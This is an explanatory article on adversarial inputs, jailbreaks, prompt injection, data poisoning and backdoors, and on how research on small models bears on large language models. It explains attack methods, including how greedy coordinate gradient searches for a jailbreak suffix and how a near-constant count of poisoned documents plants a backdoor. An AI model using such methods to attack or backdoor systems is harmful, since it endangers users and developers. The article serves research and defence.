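# Adversarial attacks and data poisoning: from small neural networks to deployed generative AI

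## The attacks, the models and the question of scale

Adversarial attacks and data poisoning are two ways of deliberately making a machine-learning system fail. In an adversarial attack, someone alters the input to a trained model so that it gives a wrong or forbidden answer. In data poisoning, someone alters the data a model learns from, so the model is already faulty when people start to use it. Researchers have studied both since the 2000s, first on spam filters and image classifiers, and later on the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, sets out the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's vocabulary for the field.

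Most controlled experiments on these attacks test models much smaller than the ones the public uses. How far the results apply to the larger models is an open question and varies by attack.

### How developers train a language model

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program shows the network examples, measures its error, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error. An image classifier trains on labeled pictures, while a language model trains on passages of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and learns to predict the next token.

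Pretraining, the first and longest stage, trains the model on this prediction task using a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model can continue a passage, but it does not dependably answer questions or refuse harmful requests. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Vassilev and colleagues illustrate the process with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. People wrote ideal answers for the model to imitate. They also compared different answers, and the developers trained a separate model to predict which ones people would prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model so that its answers scored well with the separate model. Such human-made data is much scarcer than web text but of much higher quality. Businesses that build on a finished model often fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset they choose.

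An attacker can interfere with the training data, with published model files, or with the input at the time of use. Pretraining data is exposed because developers collect it from sites they do not control. Post-training data often comes from outside contractors, and an attacker could try to get hired as one. Many developers download models that someone else trained, along with any hidden behaviour the maker put in them. Language models are vulnerable at the time of use because they receive the operator's instructions, the user's request and any document the system fetches as one stream of tokens, with no separate channel to mark which tokens are commands and which are data.

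### The attacks

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a trained model give a wrong or forbidden output. For example, someone could alter a photograph of a cat with changes in brightness too small for a person to see, so that a classifier labels it as toast.

A jailbreak is an adversarial input that lets a user get around the restrictions on a model's output. Suppose a publisher instructs its chatbot never to reveal the endings of its detective novels. A user jailbreaks the chatbot if they get the murderer's name by asking for a bedtime story with the same plot.

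In prompt injection, the attacker exploits the single stream of tokens by placing instructions in text that the model is supposed to treat as data. A recipe page might carry a hidden line telling AI systems to finish every summary with the word "banana", and an assistant that summarises the page for a visitor might then do so. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never talks to the assistant. An indirect injection often harms the user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

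Data poisoning means adding or changing training data to change what the trained model does. For example, someone might put the false statement that a certain village clock is green on dozens of web pages, hoping that a future model will repeat it. Some poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy, which ordinary testing tends to reveal. Other poisoning changes only the answers to a few chosen questions.

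A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. The trigger can be a word, a string of characters, a patch in an image or a whole situation. For example, a weather chatbot might answer in prose unless the user writes "marmalade", which makes it answer in rhyme. Testers who never type the word would see a normal chatbot. An attacker who plants a backdoor by poisoning has to influence both the training data and the later input, because someone has to supply the trigger.

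Researchers usually measure these attacks by attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wants. The rate depends on what counts as an attempt. An attacker who can try a hundred versions of a request and needs only one to work will have a higher rate than one who gets a single try, even against the same model.

### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker can read the model's parameters and knows how it works inside. This makes it possible to calculate, for every small change to the input, how the output will move. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wrote the task for images as an optimisation problem. Given an image x, a classifier f and a wrong label l, find the smallest change r for which

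f(x + r) = l,

with every pixel of x + r still in its permitted range. An exact solution is usually too hard to compute, so they looked for an approximate one by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the classifier's error with respect to the label l. Text is harder to attack this way. A pixel can become one per cent brighter, but a word has to be swapped for another word.

A black-box attacker can only send queries and see the outputs, like anyone using a commercial chatbot, but can still search for a working attack by trial and error. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. Gray-box attackers have partial knowledge of the model, for instance its design but not its parameters.

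A black-box attacker can also use white-box methods by training or downloading a substitute model, preparing the attack on it with full access, and then trying it on the target. If the attack works on the target, it has transferred. A model whose parameters are public can therefore help an attacker against one whose parameters are secret.

### Origins

These attacks are older than modern neural networks. Researchers had shown how to evade spam filters by 2004 and had poisoned a detector of computer worms by 2006. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked a simpler kind of classifier, which draws a boundary between two classes. They trained it on 100 images of handwritten digits, to tell a 7 from a 1 for example, and then computed a single mislabelled image that would do as much damage as possible. Adding that image to the training set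 raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The calculation assumed that the attacker knew the entire training set, which they conceded is generally unrealistic. A year later Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples". For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a barely visible change that caused a misclassification. In one set of photographs, the changes made AlexNet classify every image as an ostrich. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) put a backdoor in a street-sign detector by poisoning its training data. The detector performed about as well as a clean one on ordinary pictures, but it classified stop signs with a small sticker on them as speed-limit signs more than 90% of the time. A yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office also fooled it. After they retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs, its average accuracy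 was 74.9% on signs without stickers and 61.6% on signs with them.

### What counts as small, and why researchers use small models

"Small" covers a very wide range of model sizes in this literature. The digit classifier in which Gu and colleagues planted their first backdoors had about 280,000 parameters, going by the layer sizes they list. Other image classifiers have millions. The language models in poisoning experiments range from tens of millions of parameters to about 13 billion, the largest size that Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (LLMs are large language models). Older networks were not always smaller. One of the image networks that Szegedy and colleagues attacked in 2013 had about a billion parameters.

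Few developers of the largest models publish details of their training data, but Vassilev and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters would make the best use of computing power if trained on 11 trillion tokens. Both numbers are about 40 times those for the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained. In both cases the ratio is about 20 training tokens per parameter, which researchers call Chinchilla-optimal.

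The most obvious reason to work with small models is that they cost less to train. Researchers studying pretraining have to train a new model for each condition they compare, and repeat each run because chance affects the outcome. Souly and colleagues compared 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and amount of poison, with three runs of each, so they had to train 72 models. For their follow-up experiments, they avoided full training by restarting an existing model of 6.9 billion parameters from a copy saved halfway through its training.

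That model belongs to Pythia, a family of language models that Biderman and colleagues built for research and described in *Pythia* (2023). Its training data is public, every model in the family saw the data in the same order, and the builders saved copies (checkpoints) throughout training. An experimenter can therefore look up exactly which text a model had seen at any point. *Hidden Holes* (2024), a study of how language models encode information, used the family mainly for these checkpoints and gives the models' sizes as 70 million to 12 billion parameters. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) chose Pythia for its public data order, but even at this scale the cost of computing limited most of the experiments to seven checkpoints. Outside researchers have no comparable access to commercial models and cannot rerun their pretraining with one thing changed,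 whatever their budget.

Besides being larger than an experimental model, a deployed model has been through extensive post-training, works under an operator's instructions, and may have filters on its inputs and outputs. It may also browse the web or run code, which gives an attacker more places to put instructions and more to gain if the model follows them.

### How a small-model result can bear on a large one

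Four main kinds of evidence can connect a result on a small model to a claim about a large one: a trend across model sizes, transfer of the attack between models, a direct test on the large model, and a shared mechanism.

To see how model size affects an attack, experimenters run the same attack on models of increasing size and check whether it gets easier or harder. The resulting trend can mislead because it may change beyond the largest model tested, or because the experiments don't scale models the way developers do. Souly and colleagues point out that earlier pretraining experiments trained models of every size on the same amount of text, whereas developers normally train larger models on more. A trend from such experiments mixes the effect of a bigger model with the effect of less training text relative to the model's size.

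Transfer gives more concrete evidence, since the attack either works on the second model or fails, but the results are erratic. Szegedy and colleagues built adversarial images for six small digit classifiers and tried each set on the other five. Every set fooled its own classifier every time, but error rates on the others ranged from 2% to 87%. Images made for a network with 200 units in each hidden layer misled a 100-unit network 20.3% of the time, while images made for the 100-unit network misled the 200-unit one 6.6% of the time. Stronger random noise caused no errors in either network, so even 6.6% was a real effect, but nobody could have predicted it from the 20.3%. A failed transfer is the most misleading result, because the target may still be vulnerable to an attack prepared on the target itself.

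Testing an attack directly on the large model requires the least inference. Souly and colleagues tested fine-tuning attacks this way by sending poisoned datasets to GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial OpenAI model, through OpenAI's customer interface. The result holds only for one model, at one date and one stage of training. It gives no direct evidence about poisoned pretraining, which only the developer could test on a model of that kind. A failed attack also doesn't show that a better one would fail.

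The most general argument is that if small and large networks fail for the same reason, a demonstration on a small one should carry over to a large one. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made such an argument for altered images in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They held that neural networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave in a largely linear way, adding up many small contributions, so that thousands of tiny changes pushing in one direction produce a large effect. That would explain why the same altered image fools networks with different designs and training data. The argument misleads if the explanation is wrong or covers only part of the failure, and explanations have changed more than once. Earlier accounts blamed nonlinearity, and a later one holds that classifiers rely on patterns in images that do not match human perception.

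### Poisoning rate and poison count

For data poisoning, much of the question of scale depends on whether the poison is measured as a rate or a count. The poisoning rate is the poisoned share of all training data, and the poison count is the absolute number of poisoned documents or examples. The difference hardly matters on a small dataset. Biggio and colleagues added a single image to their 100, which was about 1% of the data and easy to supply.

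In web-scale text, the same poisoning rate can mean very different numbers of documents. A rate of 0.1% is 10 million tokens in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, and 10 billion tokens in a corpus of 10 trillion. The poisoned documents in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens. At that length, an attacker would need about 6,000 documents for the smaller corpus and about 6 million for the larger one. One patient person might place 6,000 documents on the web, but placing 6 million and getting them all past a developer's filters would be much harder.

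If an attack must poison a fixed share of the training data, larger training sets protect a model by diluting the poison. If it needs only a fixed number of documents, dilution gives no protection, and a larger training set gives the attacker more places to plant them. Souly and colleagues found that a near-constant number was enough for the backdoors and model sizes they tested. Their 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. The share fell about twentyfold while the number stayed the same, so how difficult the attack looks on larger models depends on which measure is used.

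## What theory says about vulnerability and model size

Theorists have proposed several causes of adversarial inputs, which lead to different predictions about whether a larger model should be safer. Theoretical work on poisoning is newer and mostly concerns very simple models, but it helps explain when an attack's success should depend on the number of poisoned examples and when it should depend on their share of the training data.

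### Many small changes in one direction

The linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues starts from a model that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. With n input values x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the score is w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Suppose an attacker may change each value by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to raise every value with a positive weight by ε and lower every value with a negative weight by ε. All the effects then point the same way, and the score moves by

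ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average absolute weight.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record is 1/255. If the average absolute weight is 0.01, changing every value by one step in the direction that raises the score raises it by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a cat, that is enough to take the model from 5% confidence to 95%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01 and each value is equally likely to move up or down, the score typically moves by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less.

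For small changes to the input, an attacker can treat a deep network as if it were linear. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a method that calculates how the network's error responds to each input value, then moves every value by a fixed amount ε in the direction that raises the error. On handwritten digits, with ε set to a quarter of the brightness range, this one-step attack raised the error rate to 99.9% for a simple linear classifier and 89.4% for a deeper network.

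The n in the formula counts input values, not parameters. By this argument, a larger model is no more vulnerable if it reads the same photograph, but it may be if it reads a higher-resolution one. If the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√n as images grow, however, the shift grows only with √n. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) supports the general direction of the argument. It found in experiments across many network designs that adversarial images became easier to construct as the number of input values rose. It leaves open whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional data or the design of the networks.

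The arithmetic is exact for a linear model, but it cannot fully explain why deep networks are vulnerable. Many networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If linearity were the cause, an image and its altered copy should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that they lay in different regions, with more boundaries along the direction of the attack than along random directions.

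### Patterns that people do not see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial vulnerability to the data. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, such as a score for how furry an image looks. In a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. A non-robust feature helps classify ordinary inputs, but an attacker can cancel or reverse its correlation with the label through changes that people hardly notice.

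They tested whether such features carry real information using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each photograph slightly so that a standard classifier put it in a different class, then relabelled it with that wrong class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats and ships as frogs. Yet a new network trained on it classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harder version, they gave all the photographs in each class the same wrong label, so a network relying on what was visible in them would learn to answer wrongly. The network still scored 43.7%. The slight alterations must have contained patterns that also help to classify unaltered photographs.

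This would explain transfer, because two networks trained on similar pictures are likely to pick up the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation on five network designs and found that attacks prepared on the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the mislabelled set.

If this account is right, adding parameters does not remove the weakness. Training for accuracy rewards any pattern that predicts the label, so a larger network is still likely to use fragile patterns unless its developers train it to ignore them. Ilyas and colleagues do not rule out other causes, and they cite adversarial images that another researcher built without using non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes their interpretation and compares the features across different training methods. This comparison is relevant to language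 models, which learn mostly without human labels.

Networks may also be vulnerable because of how they store what they learn. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied networks that represent more concepts than they have dimensions. The concepts then overlap, so an input that changes several of them slightly can change another one a lot. In synthetic tests, this overlap was enough to make a network vulnerable, and concepts overlapped in similar ways in networks trained on similar data. A larger network has more dimensions but may also learn more concepts, so increasing its size could make it either more or less vulnerable.

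### How much of image space a class takes up

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give a newer geometric account in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. For each class, they considered the set of all possible images that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample the set, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network reached that confidence. They then estimated the set's dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which it extends.

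A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. The set of images that a standard network confidently classified as "cat" had about 3,060 dimensions, while real photographs of a class had about 10 by the same measure. Almost any picture therefore has an image very close to it that the network confidently classifies as "cat". Salvatore and colleagues illustrated this with ellipsoids in 3,072 dimensions. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid was about 500 when the ellipsoid had few dimensions and about 50 when it had all 3,072. The squared distance between two random points is about 512.

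They found the same mismatch in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions and was trained on a very large collection of both. For images with 150,528 colour values, the sets for its captions had more than 135,000 dimensions, compared with about 20 for real photographs. A caption of random letters gave a set just as large as "a photo of a bedroom" did. Training on far more data had not removed the mismatch in this model, though one model is not enough to establish a trend with size. Across 18 image networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were harder to attack, but even the most robust were far from the human figure. This is only a correlation, so shrinking the sets might not make a network robust.

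### Smoothness and the number of parameters

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves the theorem most directly relevant to model size. The theorem concerns a model's Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which the output can change as the input changes. If the constant is low, no small change to the input can change the output much.

Take n training examples with d input values each, noisy labels, and a model with p parameters. Bubeck and Sellke proved that, under certain conditions, any model that fits the training data more closely than the noise would normally allow has a Lipschitz constant L of at least about

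√(nd/p),

leaving out logarithmic terms and a factor for how far below the noise level the fit goes. For 1,000 examples with 100 input values each, about 1,000 parameters are enough to fit the data, but the formula then gives a slope of at least 10. Bringing the bound down to 1 takes 100,000 parameters.

The main condition, isoperimetry, means that a smooth function has nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Some standard high-dimensional distributions, including the Gaussian, satisfy it. The chance that a given smooth function matches n labels that vary at random is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to fit. Rearranging this gives the formula.

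The theorem shows that a smooth fit requires a large model, but it does not guarantee that a large model will be smooth. A model with nd parameters can represent a smooth function that fits the data, but it can also represent any number of steep ones, and the proof does not address which of them training finds. Bubeck and Sellke also note that stopping training before the model fits the noise avoids the size requirement.

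They call their estimates for real data highly speculative. For ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, they arrived at 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks already trained for robustness on it had 100 million to 1 billion. The estimate relies on a guess about how many of the 200,000 or so input values vary independently, and it ignores constants. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) proved a version with explicit constants, including a factor of 1/512, so the guaranteed slope can be far lower than the formula without constants suggests. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) had already relaxed the conditions on the data.

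The theorem is hard to apply to language models. If every token counts as an example, a Chinchilla-optimal model has one parameter for every 20 examples, which is far fewer than nd for any d. But a model that sees most of its text only once may never fit that text below the noise level, in which case the theorem does not apply. The theorem is also about small changes to continuous inputs, whereas someone attacking a chatbot swaps whole words.

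Larger image networks had often proved more robust in experiments, and Bubeck and Sellke offered their theorem as a partial explanation. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) tentatively suggests another, based on a simplified model of memory. In this model, all the training examples together stabilize a learned pattern, while an attacker tries to disrupt it with a single altered example.

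### A weight that only poison changes

A toy model shows how the success of a poisoning attack could depend only on the number of poisoned examples. Suppose a model's score has one part that depends on ordinary words and another part w·t, where t is 1 if a trigger is present and 0 if not. The weight w starts at 0, and the trigger fully controls the answer when w reaches 1.

Training changes w in proportion to the error multiplied by t. Clean examples never contain the trigger, so for them t is 0 and w stays where it is. Each poisoned example moves w a fixed fraction η of the remaining distance towards 1. After k poisoned examples,

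w = 1 − (1 − η)ᵏ.

If η is 0.02, then w is 0.18 after 10 poisoned examples, 0.64 after 50 and 0.99 after 250. The formula does not include the number of clean examples, so w is the same whether there are a thousand or a billion of them. Souly and colleagues reported this pattern for backdoors in pretraining.

Weight decay changes the result. Developers commonly use it to keep weights small, by shrinking every weight slightly at every step of training. Clean examples then wear down the backdoor even though they never contain the trigger. Let ρ be the poisoning rate, and let each example shrink w by ηλw, where λ sets the strength of the decay. The average change per example is

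η[ρ(1 − w) − λw],

so w settles where the two terms balance, at w = ρ/(ρ + λ). The result now depends on the rate. With λ at 0.00005, 250 poisoned examples among a million give a weight of 0.83. The same 250 among ten million give 0.33, and among a hundred million 0.05. If the decay is a hundred times weaker, 250 among a hundred million still give 0.83. Dilution protects the model only once the poisoning rate is no longer large compared with the decay.

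In a real network, no weight serves only one trigger, and training on clean text keeps changing the weights that a backdoor uses. Even so, proofs for slightly richer models suggest the same conclusion. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) shows that a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor in a linear model trained with a penalty on large weights, if the example points in a direction that the clean data barely uses. The attacker has to know the training method, the strength of the penalty and the size of the training set. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) also found, for a similar class of models, that backdoors work best in directions where clean data varies little. Strengthening the trigger in the training data made the attack more successful up to a point, then less successful.

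These models cannot learn new features. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) compared such a model with one that can. They solved the equations for a single artificial neuron with a squared term to find how strong a trigger must be to work at a given poisoning rate. Without feature learning, the required strength scales as the poisoning rate to the power −1/2, so cutting the rate to a hundredth requires a trigger ten times as strong. If the neuron can adapt its feature to the trigger, the power is −1/4, and the trigger need only be about three times as strong. Small networks trained on images of digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs also needed weaker triggers when they could learn features.

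Seddik and Seddik offer this as a mechanism consistent with the near-constant poison counts in language models, but it explains them only in part. In their model, a lower poisoning rate still requires a stronger trigger, whereas Souly and colleagues kept the trigger the same as the rate fell. Seddik and Seddik's equations also assume unlimited data, so they include a poisoning rate but no poison count.

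### How general damage grows with the poisoning rate

An attacker might want to make a model worse at everything instead of planting a backdoor. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how this damage grows with the poisoning rate ε. They measured the damage by comparing the perplexity (a score for how badly a model predicts text) of poisoned and clean models on clean text.

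They first proved that in a smooth theory the damage is proportional to ε². A case with one parameter θ shows why. Let the loss on clean data be θ²/2, which is lowest at θ = 0, and the loss on poison be (θ − 1)²/2, which is lowest at θ = 1. Training on a mixture minimises

(1 − ε)θ²/2 + ε(θ − 1)²/2,

and the minimum is at θ = ε. The parameter has moved in proportion to the poison, but the clean loss is flat at the bottom, so it rises by only ε²/2. Halving the poison cuts the damage to a quarter. The general proof covers any number of parameters, provided the losses are smooth, training reaches the minimum, and the clean loss curves upward in every direction there.

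Their own training runs did not fit this. They trained language models of five sizes, from 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, on ordinary web text mixed with poisoned conversations, in which a trigger was followed by either gibberish or a switch into French. The damage grew roughly as a power of ε, but the exponent was not a whole number. It drifted during training and, with the gibberish poison, was higher for larger models by the planned end of training.

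They propose that the cause is heavy-tailed data, in which rare examples have very large effects. They analyzed this in a simplified model where the chance that an example's size exceeds t is t^(−q), so a smaller q means more extreme examples. The learner cuts off everything above some limit. A low limit discards useful information from rare clean examples, while a high limit gives poisoned examples more influence. The best limit changes with the amount of poison, so the smoothness that the ε² result requires no longer holds.

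With plenty of data for each parameter, the damage then grows as ε to the power 2 − 2/q. When the number of parameters grows in step with the number of examples, the power is q/(q + 2). For q = 2, the powers are 1 and 0.5, so cutting the poison to a hundredth would reduce the damage a hundredfold in the first case and tenfold in the second. Under the smooth theory, the same cut would reduce it ten thousandfold.

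Simulations of the simplified model matched both powers. The link to real language models is weaker, and Halder and colleagues describe it as a hypothesis. They suggest that limited training time acts as the cut-off, because a model learns slowly in directions where its loss is nearly flat. Their measurements on a 168-million-parameter model suggest that there are enough such directions.

The study also has little bearing on backdoors. The poison contained a trigger, but Halder and colleagues did not report how often it worked, and they used higher poisoning rates than backdoor studies do. In Seddik and Seddik's model, accuracy on clean inputs falls in proportion to the square of the poisoning rate, so a small amount of poison can install a working trigger and barely affect ordinary tests.

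### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether inspection can always find a backdoor. Their attacker is the party that trains the model. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but can get any application approved by changing a few minor digits, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

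One construction uses digital signatures, which let software check that a message comes from the holder of a secret key. The company adds a check to the classifier that sets the answer whenever certain digits of an application form a valid signature for the rest. Someone who can only query the classifier cannot feasibly find an input on which its answer differs from the clean version's. Reading the code would reveal the check but would not enable anyone to forge a signature. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they do, and much of modern cryptography depends on it.

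The other construction withstands full inspection of the parameters and the training data. It applies to a restricted type of network with one hidden layer, in which the first set of weights is random and training adjusts only the second. The company follows the training procedure as specified but draws the random weights from a rigged distribution. To tell these weights from properly random ones, an inspector would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is infeasible. A variant for another kind of network relies on the assumed difficulty of finding a faint pattern in high-dimensional noise. Both have a practical weakness, since anyone who sees one triggered input next to its original can work out the key.

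These proofs do not cover networks whose weights all change during training, as they do in a language model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reports that in 2024 Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the network design behind language models. That too requires control over the weights, which someone who plants web pages does not have. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors made by poisoning data would probably be detectable.

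Kaneko proved a limit on what such poisoning can hide. The result applies when the attacker's secret rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If the model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too by running the same training. Poisoning cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

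Kaneko tested this by fine-tuning four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacked models distinguished triggers from other sequences with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85–93%. Under a hard rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sets of models stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing, even though the attacked models had memorised most of their training examples.

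The proof assumes that the defender has a supply of labelled triggers, but a defender who does not know that a backdoor exists has none. The proof also does not cover poison whose text the attacker has optimised against a secret key, because the secret then affects the text as well as the labels.

### Possibility and rates

Theory can establish whether something is possible under stated conditions. Goodfellow and colleagues point to a theorem that a deep network with enough units can approximate any function, including one that resists small changes to its input, so deep networks are not inevitably vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a model from a dishonest supplier can pass every efficient test and still contain a backdoor. The toy model shows that a larger training set does not necessarily dilute an attack.

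How often an attack works on a particular model depends on quantities that these theories take as given. In the toy model, the quantity is the strength of weight decay relative to the poisoning rate, and changing the decay a hundredfold moved the final weight from 0.05 to 0.83. In the law of robustness, it is the number of independent directions in the data, which Bubeck and Sellke could estimate only to within a factor of ten for handwritten digits. In Halder and colleagues' theory, it is how extreme the rare examples are. None of the theories predicts these values for a commercial language model, and most of the proofs describe far simpler networks.

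## Experiments on altered inputs across model sizes

Many experiments on how attack success changes with language model size use greedy coordinate gradient, an automatic search for a string of text that makes the model fail.

### How greedy coordinate gradient works

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for jailbreaking chatbots. The attacker, who needs white-box access, adds a suffix (a short run of tokens) to the unchanged request and keeps changing the suffix until the model begins its answer by agreeing. For a chatbot that must not reveal the endings of detective novels, the target could be "Sure, the murderer is". A model that begins this way usually goes on to give the answer.

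If x is the whole prompt, including the suffix, and t is the target opening, the search tries to minimise the loss

L = −log p(t | x),

where p(t | x) is the probability that the model continues x with t. Using natural logarithms, the loss is 4.6 when that probability is 1% and 0.7 when it is 50%.

Because tokens can only be swapped whole, the search represents each position in the suffix as a list of numbers, one for each token in the model's vocabulary, with a 1 for the current token and a 0 for every other. The gradient of the loss with respect to these numbers estimates how much each replacement would raise or lower the loss. This estimate is reliable only for tiny changes, and swapping a token is a large change, so the search uses it only to shortlist replacements.

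For each position, the attack keeps the k tokens with the lowest estimated loss. It picks B swaps at random from these shortlists, runs the model on each resulting prompt and measures the true loss. It then makes the swap with the lowest loss and repeats the process with new gradients. With a ten-token suffix and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 500,000 possible single swaps. At the typical settings of k = 256 and B = 128, the gradient narrows these down to 2,560, and the model runs on only 128 prompts per round.

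An older method, AutoPrompt, chose one position in advance and looked for replacements only there. In tests, AutoPrompt got Vicuna, an open chatbot, to produce the exact target text for 25% of requests, and greedy coordinate gradient did so for 88%. Greedy coordinate gradient can also add up the losses for several requests to look for one suffix that works on many of them.

### Classifiers with 8 million to 14 billion parameters

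Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, compared Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They turned most of them into classifiers by replacing the output layer with one that chooses between two labels, then fine-tuned each on 20,000 examples of a task.

In six classification tasks, the models had to separate spam from ordinary email, tell positive film reviews from negative ones, pick the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, pick the more harmless of two, check whether two passwords matched, and decide which of two words was longer. The Qwen2.5 models did only the first four. In a seventh task, Qwen2.5 chatbots received harmful questions, and another model judged whether they had answered.

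Classifiers can be compared across a very wide range of sizes because even tiny ones do well on most of these tasks and each answer is clearly right or wrong. Attack success rate here means the share of inputs that a model classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly afterwards. For the chatbots, it covers only questions they had refused at first.

All three attacks added a suffix to the input. The simplest tried random sets of ten tokens until one worked. Greedy coordinate gradient optimised a ten-token suffix separately for each input. BEAST, which needs no gradients, built a 25-token suffix one token at a time, keeping the seven best versions at each step.

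The effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, the greedy coordinate gradient attack succeeded against the smallest Pythia model almost every time and against the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference on word length. Larger Qwen2.5 classifiers were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam, and there was no clear trend on helpfulness.

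The percentages depend on how long the search ran. Howe and colleagues ran it for only ten rounds on film reviews, spam and passwords, and two on the other classification tasks, so that the rates would not all be near 0% or 100%. A longer search would have succeeded against the largest model more often.

Success rose smoothly as they spent more computing power on the attack. If r is the success rate and C the computing power, their results roughly follow

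log₁₀(r / (1 − r)) = a·log₁₀(C) + b,

where a and b depend on the model, task and attack. While r is small, it grows roughly as C to the power a. If a is 0.5, for example, a hundred times more computing power makes a low success rate ten times higher. To compare sizes fairly, Howe and colleagues divided C by the computing power that went into pretraining the model. Otherwise a large model would look safer simply because each run costs more. Even by this measure, larger models were usually more expensive to attack, and a was often smaller for them. There were exceptions, including BEAST on spam, where extra computing power helped the attacker more against larger models.

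### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model and then train it to respond correctly to the altered inputs. In each round, Howe and colleagues prepared 200 new attacks on the current version of a classifier, added them to a pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. As the classifier improved, they gradually lengthened the search for each attack from 8 steps to 64.

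On several tasks, five rounds of this training reduced attack success from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for every model size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computing power overall, because each round used more.

The protection also extended to some attacks the models had not trained on. Models of all sizes trained against greedy coordinate gradient became more resistant to BEAST. When the attacker put the adversarial tokens nine-tenths of the way through the text instead of at the end, the larger models kept most of their resistance and the smaller ones kept less. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model size was reliably protected. Placement matters outside the laboratory because attackers choose where to put the text.

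Howe and colleagues then compared the computing power available to each side. For each model size, they plotted the computing power D spent on adversarial training against the computing power A that an attacker would need per input for a 2% success rate. Both axes were logarithmic, so a straight line with slope s means that

A = c·Dˢ,

where c is a constant for that model. If s is 1, doubling D doubles A, so the attacker has to double their spending just to keep the same success rate. If s is 0.5, doubling D raises A by only about 41%, and an attacker who also doubles their spending will succeed more than 2% of the time.

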